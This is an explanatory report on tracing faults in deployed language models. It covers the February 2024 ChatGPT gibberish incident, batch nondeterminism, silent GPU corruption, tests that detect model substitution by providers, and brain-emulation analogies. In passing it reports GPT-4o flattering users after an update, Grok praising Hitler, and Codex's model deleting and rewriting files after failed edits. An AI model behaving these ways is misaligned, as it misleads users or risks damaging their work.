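Users began posting examples on Tuesday 20 February 2024. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* describes mixtures of English, Spanish and gibberish, and a phrase that repeated until it filled the screen. Answers often started normally and then became incoherent, though much of the nonsense was grammatical. When a Reddit user asked what a computer is, the reply included "a mouse of science, an easy draw of a sad few", according to Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024). One commenter there compared the answers to Wernicke's aphasia, a disorder in which people speak fluently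 but make little sense.

The status page OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) gives times without a time zone, but the first three match UTC:

| Entry | Time on the page | Pacific time, if the page uses UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating | 20 February, 11:40 PM | Tuesday, 3:40 PM |
| Identified | 20 February, 11:47 PM | Tuesday, 3:47 PM |
| Monitoring | 21 February, 12:59 AM | Tuesday, 4:59 PM |
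| Resolved | 21 February, 7:14 AM | Tuesday, 11:14 PM |
| Write-up published | 22 February, 1:02 AM | Wednesday, 5:02 PM |

Gizmodo, however, reported at the time that OpenAI marked the problem as resolved at 11:14 AM Eastern time on Wednesday, nine hours later than the table suggests. The incident therefore lasted about seven and a half hours according to the table, or sixteen and a half according to Gizmodo. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* reports that ChatGPT's account on X posted on Wednesday morning that it "went a little off the rails yesterday".

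### What OpenAI left out

In a seven-sentence write-up, OpenAI blamed the failure on "an optimization to the user experience" and added that "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". It found the cause and rolled out a fix.

The write-up also explains, for general readers, that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers", meaning the numbers that stand for tokens. This confused some people. *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the model had chosen sensible tokens that the software then turned into the wrong words. The symptoms make this unlikely, because neighbouring token numbers often stand for unrelated strings, so mixing them up would break the grammar from the first word. Wrong probabilities are a better explanation, because each badly chosen token becomes part of the input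 for the next one, and an answer can therefore start well and get steadily worse.

OpenAI did not describe the optimisation. It dated the bug to 20 February but gave no hour, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the fault spread or how long OpenAI took to notice it. The "investigating" and "identified" notices were posted seven minutes apart, but that doesn't establish how long the diagnosis took. OpenAI also didn't say what share of users were affected. Its phrase "GPU configurations" could refer to the type of chip, the number of chips that run one copy together, or their software settings.

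One commenter on Language Log guessed that OpenAI had run calculations with too little precision. Another repeated a theory that a kernel was dividing by a number that was correct only for the original number of GPUs. OpenAI never confirmed either, but a single wrong divisor could do a lot of damage. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15 and 100,000 other tokens each have a logit of 0. Under the softmax formula at temperature 1, the right token has a probability of 97 per cent. If a kernel wrongly halves every logit, that falls to less than 2 per cent, and the sampling code nearly always picks another token.

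### Why correct kernels can disagree

A working kernel can also change an answer, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Splitting the sum between a chip's cores changes that order.

Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If one of its cores does all the work from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100 each time, and the total is 100. If two cores share the work, the first gets 100 from 100 + 0.4 and the second gets 0.8 from 0.4 + 0.4. Together these make 100.8, which rounds to 101. (The exact total is 101.2.)

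A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores. A user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that identical requests get different answers at temperature zero mainly because batch size varies. The lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. But when it multiplied one row of numbers alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the result for that row changed. The kernels that language models normally use to produce answers avoid the cause many engineers had blamed, a race between cores in which the chip adds partial results in whatever order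 the cores finish.

The lab then asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. The first difference came at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but the model then had different text to continue from.

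To remove the variation, the lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. It needed to change only normalisation (which rescales the model's internal numbers), matrix multiplication and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). For attention, the new kernel splits sums into pieces of a fixed size, so a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

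The batch-invariant kernels were slower. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, still 62 per cent longer than with the ordinary kernels. The developers of SGLang, another open serving program, later cut the overhead to about 34 per cent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

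### Cheaper ways to get the same answer twice

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant kernels slow down every user on a server, including those who don't need repeatable answers. In their test, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the whole batch switched to the slower kernels and output fell to about 415 tokens per second.

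They also measured how rarely the variation changes a token. They ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then again in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, the two answers to most requests soon had little in common.

In their alternative, the server generates tokens with its ordinary fast kernels, then recalculates them in fixed-size groups so that the additions always happen in the same order. It releases the tokens that match, and if a token doesn't match, it goes back to the last one that did. More than half of requests needed no correction, and requests that don't have to be repeatable can skip the check.

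*CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels too, but controls the size and shape of the batches they process. Many kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch's shape stays the same. The method produced 15 to 324 per cent more output than batch-invariant kernels on three large models. It works best when many requests run at once and all of them must be repeatable.

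Repeatable answers also help find faults, because any difference between two servers that should match exactly is a reason to investigate. Gond and colleagues mention bugs that arise only with certain batches, as the TPU compiler bug in Claude's sampling code did.

Variation can be harmless even between very different kinds of hardware. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) compares models trained on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs, with thousands of chips in each run. Training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, differed by no more than 0.3 per cent.

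### Chips that miscalculate silently

A chip can also be defective even if the kernels running on it are correct. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error.

Most measurements come from training, where thousands of chips work on one model for weeks. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Over 35 million GPU-hours (one GPU running for an hour), they found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or roughly one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

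Other companies report rates of a similar order. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an earlier estimate from Google of one event every week or two while training Gemini. It also cites six interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours if every GPU ran throughout. Meta's rate isn't directly comparable with ByteDance's, because Meta counted only errors that interrupted the job, while only 3 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

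On a newer Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent of the total, came from silent corruption or other numerical errors. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, traced all 37 to seven machines. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the visible damage was a sudden jump of more than 10 million in each of 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion.

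Meta (2025) puts the general rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of stray bit flips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, reports that at least ten times as many defective chips get through factory tests as the industry aims for.

Chips can also develop the fault later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips went into service, and about 40 per cent appeared around a year afterwards. Standard monitoring of temperature, clock speed and memory errors showed nothing unusual.

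The errors are hard to reproduce because they can depend on the kernel, the number format and the size of the numbers. When engineers ran one training job ten times from the same starting point, it went wrong in runs 1 and 2, went normally in runs 3 and 4, then went wrong again in runs 5 and 6 at different steps. Engineers usually suspect the software first and may spend days or weeks looking for a bug. Lei and colleagues found that the manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught only two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed earlier tests, so the remaining faults were probably the hardest to find.

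Wrong results may also look like ordinary numbers. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Only 1.01 per cent of the resulting silent errors gave infinity or "not a number", the values that software most easily recognises as wrong.

### Telling the three apart

Comparing the same calculation on different chips can separate harmless variation from a wrong kernel and a faulty chip. The table shows what engineers would typically see if they fixed the input, the batch and the order of addition:

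| | Same chip, repeated | Another chip of the same type | Another type of chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | Identical results | Identical results | Tiny differences |
| Kernel wrong on one type of chip | The same wrong result | The same wrong result | Correct, with tiny differences |
| One faulty chip | Often correct, sometimes wrong | Correct | Correct, with tiny differences |

Zheng and colleagues find faulty GPUs by giving groups of chips identical work and comparing the results bit by bit. This method would not expose a kernel that is wrong on every chip of that type, because all the chips would produce the same wrong result. To find such an error, engineers need to compare the result with one from a different type of chip or a slower, trusted version of the calculation.

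Real faults don't always fit the table. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs got every calculation wrong in one number format, so repeating the work on that chip would have made the fault look like a bad kernel.

### Reach, detection and repair

A kernel bug can affect every request that runs on the faulty configuration, and it can spread as fast as the operator installs the code.

A faulty chip affects far fewer copies of the model. Suppose one chip in 1,000 is faulty and each copy runs on eight chips. About 0.8 per cent of copies would use at least one faulty chip ($1 - 0.999^8$), and many of their answers would still be normal because the errors are intermittent. OpenAI's Codex team found slight problems of this sort on some older machines in 2025, though it did not say whether the chips were miscalculating.

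A faulty chip can do more harm during training. The chips continually exchange results, so a wrong number from one can enter the weights, which every copy of the finished model would share. Replacing the chip would not repair those weights, so engineers have to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the error, and train again from there.

Users can easily spot gross errors such as ChatGPT's, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the fault on the day it began. But a kernel that made answers 1 per cent worse might go unnoticed for months among the normal differences between servers.

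Once engineers identify a faulty kernel, they can restore the old code without changing the weights. OpenAI didn't say whether it did this or corrected the new code. Either way, any nonsense already in a conversation would still have been part of the input to later answers, so the user might have needed to start a new chat.

A defective chip has to come out of service. After a diagnostic tool found a memory fault on one of a machine's GPUs, Lei and colleagues rebooted the machine. The GPU then passed every offline test, but the same fault returned a month later.

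## Spread, detection and reversal compared across the origins

This table takes one case from each origin. Times run from when the fault first reached users, unless a cell says otherwise.

| Origin and case | Time to full reach | Reach | First signal | Time to diagnosis | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: glitch tokens | None, present at release | Every copy, but only when someone types the token | Researchers noticed odd strings while grouping tokens | About 4 years after GPT-2 introduced the token list | No sound version to go back to; an apparent patch to ChatGPT by 14 February 2023 |
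| Fine-tuning update: flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 1 day | Everyone using ChatGPT's default model | Testers' unease before release, then user complaints | About 3 days to judge the model faulty, 8 to publish a tentative cause | About 5 days |
| System prompt and settings: Grok, July 2025 | Unknown | Every reply by the bot on X, though it showed mainly in hostile threads | Public replies on X | Less than 5 days | 16 hours, by switching the bot off |
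| Prompt rewriter (probable): Gemini, February 2024 | Unknown, probably present at launch | Unknown | Users' posts on X | Unknown | About 3 weeks to the pause, then 6 months to a new version |
| Routing and sampling code: misrouted Claude requests, 2025 | 26 days | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% at the peak | User complaints | At most 30 days | 42 days on Anthropic's own platform |
| Hardware kernels: ChatGPT, February 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Users' posts of nonsense answers | Unknown | 7.5 or 16.5 hours after OpenAI's first notice |

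How quickly people noticed a fault seems to depend more on its symptoms than on its origin. Nonsense from ChatGPT and praise of Hitler from Grok drew attention within hours. Reward signals caused both GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. Users complained about the flattery within days, but OpenAI explained the goblins more than five months after they appeared.

Origin matters more for reversal, but it isn't a reliable guide there either. OpenAI put the old GPT-4o weights back in about 24 hours, while Anthropic's routing fix took 12 days to reach all of its own servers, even though a small change to routing code might be expected to take less time than replacing a model's weights.

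These are only a few cases, and in all of them somebody noticed the fault. A fault that made answers slightly worse for a month and disappeared with the next update would probably leave no record.

### Why benchmarks miss narrow faults

Suppose a model normally answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly, and a fault lowers this to 60 per cent for the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests, as Claude's misrouting did at first, the overall score would drop by 0.16 percentage points. At the misrouting's peak of 16 per cent, it would drop by 3.2 points.

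To tell such a drop from chance, engineers can compare two sets of answers, one from before the fault and one from after. They might want a test at the 5 per cent significance level that catches a real drop 80 per cent of the time. Each set then needs about this many answers:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the healthy score and $d$ is the drop, both as fractions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent level and the 80 per cent chance of detection.

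| What the engineers test | Drop in score | Answers needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, with the fault in 0.8% of requests | 0.16 points | About 980,000 |
| All traffic, with the fault in 16% of requests | 3.2 points | About 2,450 |
| Only the affected servers | 20 points | About 80 |

Because the formula squares the drop, detecting a fault with 20 times the reach takes 1/400 as many answers. The formula uses the same variance for both sets. Correcting for the difference raises the middle figure to about 2,590, and the last row already includes this correction. Asking the same questions in both sets would reduce all three numbers somewhat, because some of the variation comes from differences in question difficulty.

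Testing each group of servers separately therefore takes far fewer answers. Suppose an operator has 50 combinations of chip, location and software version. Fifty tests at the 5 per cent level would produce two or three false alarms even if every server were healthy, so the engineers might use a 0.1 per cent level instead. Each test then needs two sets of about 170 answers, or about 17,000 answers in all, compared with nearly 2 million for the test in the first row. But this works only if the fault follows one of the divisions the engineers chose. The top-k bug in Claude's sampling code appeared only at certain batch sizes, so dividing the servers by location would not have isolated it.

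A distinctive symptom is also easy to find. If healthy answers to English questions never contain Thai characters, one answer that does is enough to reveal a fault. If the fault affects 0.8 per cent of answers, a sample of 200 has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one of them ($1 - 0.992^{200}$).

### Changing one layer at a time

Once engineers have an example of a fault, they can repeat the request with one layer changed and everything else the same:

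1. Save the complete input as the model received it, including the system prompt and any rewritten request, along with the settings. Run it many times and count how often the fault appears.
2. Run the same input on the same weights at another provider. If the fault becomes much rarer, suspect the first provider's serving stack and go to step 5.
3. Go back to the original server and remove the system prompt. Then undo the rewriter's changes and restore the default settings, one at a time. If the fault becomes much rarer after one of these changes, that text or setting contributes to it.
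4. Run the original input on an earlier version of the model. If the fault is absent there, suspect a later fine-tuning update. If it is in every version built on the same pretraining, suspect the pretraining.
5. Run the input on another type of chip. If the fault disappears, suspect a kernel or a faulty chip. If it remains, send the input directly to each group of servers and compare their sampling code and configuration.

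The count in step 1 matters because sampling is random. A fault that appears in 10 per cent of runs will be absent from five runs in a row 59 per cent of the time, so someone who tried another provider five times could easily conclude that the switch had fixed it.

Step 2 usually changes more than one thing. *DiFR* (2025) compares five public deployments of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with a local copy, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. A provider's answers may differ from the local copy's because the provider has compressed the weights heavily, or because it uses a different tokenizer or chat template (the pattern that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads).

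Providers of the same weights can also differ in quality. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that run gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, and finds a 12.5-point gap between the best and worst on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. It attributes the gap to "Turbo" versions that use an 8-bit number format. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) finds that most providers of a given model do about equally well, but a few match the rest on one benchmark and fall far behind on another. A check against a second provider should therefore use the exact input that failed. The two runs should also happen at about the same time, because quality had shifted when the same study repeated its measurements after 13 and 43 days.

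Outsiders can't complete every step. They can often avoid an app's system prompt by calling the model through its API, but this may also change the settings and the servers. They can complete step 4 only if a company still offers the earlier version.

### Faults that defeat this procedure

The procedure assumes that a single layer is responsible. Grok's replies in July 2025 may have needed both the restored instructions and a tendency in the weights. If so, removing the instructions would stop the replies, and so would running the instructions on another model. An engineer who ran only one of these tests would blame only the prompt or only the weights. If two layers could each cause the symptom alone, changing either one would leave the symptom in place, and the tests would wrongly rule out both, as with the paired prompt lines in the Claude Code example.

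Some faults depend on conditions that repeating a request doesn't recreate. Claude Code's caching bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so repeating the request in a new conversation would have produced normal answers.

Timing can also mislead. The compiler bug behind Claude's missing tokens surfaced when Anthropic replaced its sampling code, so comparing the old and new versions would suggest that the new code was at fault. Two weeks earlier, on 11 August 2025, the engineers had merged a small test program that seemed to reproduce the root cause of the December problem, but Anthropic says it only reproduced the expected result of a compiler setting.

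### OpenAI's search for a decline in Codex

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a decline in its own use or its main product figures. In late October it assigned a group of engineers to spend a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

They first removed as many variables as they could. All OpenAI employees moved to the same setup as customers. The engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn particular pieces of code on or off, and began to remove 80 more. Tibo's report of 31 October describes checks on nearly every layer:

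| What they checked | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program on the user's computer | Tests of every version from 0.40 onwards | No decline |
| Prompts | Tests of two months of changes | No decline |
| Software that passes requests to the model | Review of over 100 code changes, and a comparison of the tokens sent to the model over several months | Two extra newline characters, with no effect on performance |
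| Sampling code | Investigation of answers that switched language | A bug in fewer than 0.25% of sessions |
| Hardware | Tests on each type of machine | Slight problems with some older machines |
| Long conversations | Tests of sessions with repeated summaries | Performance fell as the number of summaries rose |

The last finding concerns compaction, in which Codex asks the model to summarise a conversation that has nearly filled its context window, then starts again from the summary. A growing share of sessions used compaction, so users could get worse results without any new bug, just because their conversations were longer. OpenAI improved how Codex handles repeated summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

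The engineers also found that when the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which could cause trouble if something interrupted it halfway. To look for patterns they hadn't thought of, they built statistical models relating the rate at which users kept using Codex to hardware, program version, time of day and other factors. The results gave some support to the finding about older machines.

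The search found no single large cause, but it missed at least one fault. Fitch, an outside developer, traced a slowdown to a Codex version released on 1 October, which stopped passing on the environment variables that tell other programs where to find their code libraries. Without them, programs that Codex started would often load a different library instead of reporting an error, and could then run very slowly. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

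The affected version was 0.43, so OpenAI had presumably tested it. The fault is easy to miss in a standard test environment because it affects only people whose tools depend on those variables. This is Fitch's own account, but the quick fix suggests that OpenAI accepted the diagnosis.

### Comparing an API with the original weights

Outsiders who can't inspect a company's servers can still compare its model's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. They send the same prompts to an API and to the reference weights, and measure how often two answers to a prompt have the same character or token in the same position. The test statistic is

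$$D = M_{\text{ref}} + M_{\text{API}} - 2M_{\text{mixed}}$$

Here $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the average match between two answers from the reference weights, $M_{\text{API}}$ is the average between two answers from the API, and $M_{\text{mixed}}$ is the average between one answer from each. If both sources behave alike, the three averages are about equal and $D$ is close to zero. If the averages are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30, $D$ is 0.28. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often $D$ is at least that large.

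In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, so it typically caught about three in four cases where the model had compressed weights or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in its word choice). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it). The endpoints belonged to nine companies and ran four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's and none of Together AI's, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

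A failed test doesn't show that the answers are worse. On a coding benchmark, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance $D$ and the difference in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.392$).

Honest providers also use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, sets the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate the resulting differences. With that threshold and 200 requests, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a provider that sent 10 per cent of its requests to a cheaper model.

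The alternative in *API-TAIL* measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model. It then adjusts the temperature in the calculation to cancel any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still very improbable. A new temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model adds a few very improbable ones. With 200 requests, the method detected a substitute answering 10 per cent of them at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged endpoints with no substitution at most 6.9 per cent of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release in the same model family, it detected no substitution.

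Whether a batch of answers has shifted as a whole or contains only a few odd ones could also help diagnose the failure's origin. But a sampling bug that spoiled a few answers might look much like a substitute model.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an endpoint serves the model it claims to by asking about facts at the edge of that model's knowledge, including some that the model gets wrong in the same way each time. Other models are less likely to make the same mistakes. Of 28 endpoints audited on six platforms, 7 gave answers inconsistent with the official versions. In simulations, the method caught 95 per cent of resellers that sent 15 per cent of requests elsewhere.

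The results of these tests depend heavily on the prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines a small Qwen model with its weights compressed from 16 bits to 4. A prompt that allows very varied answers revealed the compression in 42 per cent of queries, but one with more predictable answers revealed it in 6 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers, also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a provider, because the test covers only the prompts it used.

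### Moonshot's checks on Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K2, tests other companies' deployments of the model with a verifier that focuses on tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program replays a fixed set of conversations through a provider's API and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports whether the model calls tools in the same situations across providers and whether the calls follow the required format. In the results for 15 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls through Moonshot's API and 1,703, or 13 per cent fewer, through another provider, Fireworks. All the calls were in the correct format, so a check of the format alone would not have revealed the difference.

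Part of such a gap may be harmless, because the test ran at temperature 1, where answers vary from run to run. Moonshot reports only that its own faster Turbo service scores at least 73 per cent for similarity in when the model calls tools.

### Watching an API for changes

Outsiders can also compare an API with its own past behaviour, which doesn't require a trusted copy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log probability over many requests, then calculate how far these averages move between two periods. If three tokens' averages go from −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3, they move by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for a mean change of 0.2.

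In experiments on open models, checking the token probabilities that a model returned was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 US cents a year, compared with 146 dollars for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

The researchers tracked 189 endpoints over more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so those changes remain unconfirmed.

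The method usually can't distinguish new weights from new infrastructure. In one case, though, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had changed the tokenizer.

Many providers return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in their models by finding prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model can make one of these tokens far more likely than the other. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and an update raises one of them by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. At temperature 0.01, it rises to more than 99 per cent, because dividing by the temperature turns the gap of 0.05 into 5.

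Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed 8 lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026 the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with about twice as many weights.

A monitor that sends one request an hour could easily miss a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted, each independently, all 24 of the monitor's daily requests would go to healthy servers on about 82 per cent of days ($0.992^{24}$). Hourly monitoring is better suited to changes that affect every request, such as new weights.

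### Where a fault began and where the operator patched it

Operators often make their first repair in whichever layer they can change fastest, which may not be where the fault began:

| Fault | Where it began | Where the operator first patched it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Fine-tuning update | System prompt |
| GPT-5.5's goblins in Codex | Earlier training | System prompt |
| Grok 4 giving its surname as "Hitler" | Web pages that its search found | System prompt |
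| Most likely token missing in Claude, December 2024 | Mismatched number formats in compiled code | Sampling code |

The place of repair is therefore weak evidence of the origin, as outsiders discovered when they blamed GPT-4o's system prompt.

A patch in another layer, like the goblin line in Codex, also protects only the requests that pass through that layer. If the operator removes the patch, the fault can return, so engineers need a record of why each patch is there.

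Patches can cause new faults, as the length limit for Opus 4.7 did. Anthropic also addressed that wordiness through training and the way Claude Code displays the model's reasoning.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A company can roll back a hosted model because it controls the servers. Open weights are files that anyone can download and run. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version and tell people to switch, but it can't replace or delete the copies on other people's machines, and it may not know who has them.

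The same is true of smaller files that come with the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to make Kimi K2's tool calling on vLLM match that of Moonshot's own service. It recommends versions of the model whose chat templates are newer than particular revisions. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K2 earlier and hasn't updated the files still has the old template.

People also build new models from downloaded ones, as Rakuten did with a Mistral model, and correcting the original doesn't fix the new models either.

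A recall can partly succeed when most people use a model through a few hosting companies, because each company can switch all its customers to another model at once. Together AI did this when it redirected Mistral requests, although customers who relied on the old model's exact behaviour would have had to find that model elsewhere.

Permanent copies make diagnosis easier because anyone who keeps the old and new weights of an open model can run the same prompt on both, even years later.

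## Which of these faults would recur in copied brain emulations

A brain emulation, like a set of downloaded weights, would be a file that people could store, copy and run. But it would change as it ran, because it would have to learn and remember as a person does. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so a comparison with chatbots rests on published arguments about emulations and on inference.

### From a brain to a running model

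Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, divide the work into three stages:

1. **Scan.** Machines cut a preserved brain into very thin slices and record them in enough detail to show how its neurons connect. This destroys the brain.
2. **Translate.** Software traces each neuron through the images, identifies its type and its synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and estimates properties such as the strength of each synapse.
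3. **Run.** A computer repeatedly applies rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. A body simulator turns the brain's signals into movements and sends sensations back, either from a virtual world or from a robot.

To emulate a brain, engineers would need to understand how its small parts affect one another, but not how it produces thoughts. This depends on scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail, small events don't matter to larger ones. Computers have this separation, so a programmer can reproduce what a chip does without modelling its electric currents. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation may be infeasible if brains have no such level.

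An emulation also has to behave like the original for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up. A true emulation would either remember it or report that it couldn't.

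### How far the work has come

Researchers have complete wiring maps of the brains of a small worm and the fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped in similar detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Nobody has yet individually recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names a lack of good data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It describes emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, as possible within the decade.

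Eon Systems claims to be part of the way to brain emulation. Holod's *Ученый назвал возможным перенос человеческого сознания в симуляцию* (2026) reports that the company built a model of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, that predicted the fly's movements with up to 95 per cent accuracy. The company later connected the model to a virtual body, which walked, groomed itself and found food. Flies in general do these things, so this doesn't establish that the model reproduces one particular fly and what that fly had learned, which is the standard that matters for copying a person.

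In November 2026 Stanford announced an attempt to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Scientists plan to collect data for it over five years, but its feasibility and usefulness remain in question, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A model trained on recordings of brain activity may be closer to the diary example than to an emulation. A recent review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick argues that the limit on copying a living person's brain is how completely scientists can measure it, as described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

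In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons thinks people alive now could plausibly see the first running human brain emulation, probably in the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate.

### One worker, copied many times

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers how employers might use cheap emulations. Employers could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best, rested and free of distractions. For each short job, they would start a copy from that state and delete it when the job was done. If a job required background knowledge, they could teach one copy, save its new state and copy that.

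Shulman uses the term superorganism for a group of related copies that accept being deleted for their shared aims. He imagines billions of copies of one saved state staffing an army, a civil service and a police force. Any fault in that state would be in every copy.

Each origin of a chatbot fault has a rough counterpart here:

| Origin in a chatbot | Counterpart in an emulation | Argued in the literature | Inference |
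|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A trait or illness of the scanned person, or an error in the scan | Copies start with the same dispositions, and scans have gaps | Some errors would affect emulations of different people |
| Fine-tuning update | Training or editing before copying | Most edits would do harm | The copy that tests best may have a hidden fault |
| System prompt | A briefing for all copies | Employers could save a copy after teaching it about a job | A bad briefing would have effects after its withdrawal |
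| Prompt rewriter | Faulty simulated senses | An emulation needs a virtual or robotic body | Copies might adapt to the fault |
| Routing and sampling code | Faulty random noise | Computer-generated noise should be good enough | A broken generator would affect every copy that used it |
| Hardware kernels | Wrong arithmetic | Errors smaller than the brain's own noise should not matter | The brain would learn from the wrong results |

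Routing is the weakest match. A dispatcher could send a job to a copy trained for other work, but that copy could say so.

### Faults that date from the scan

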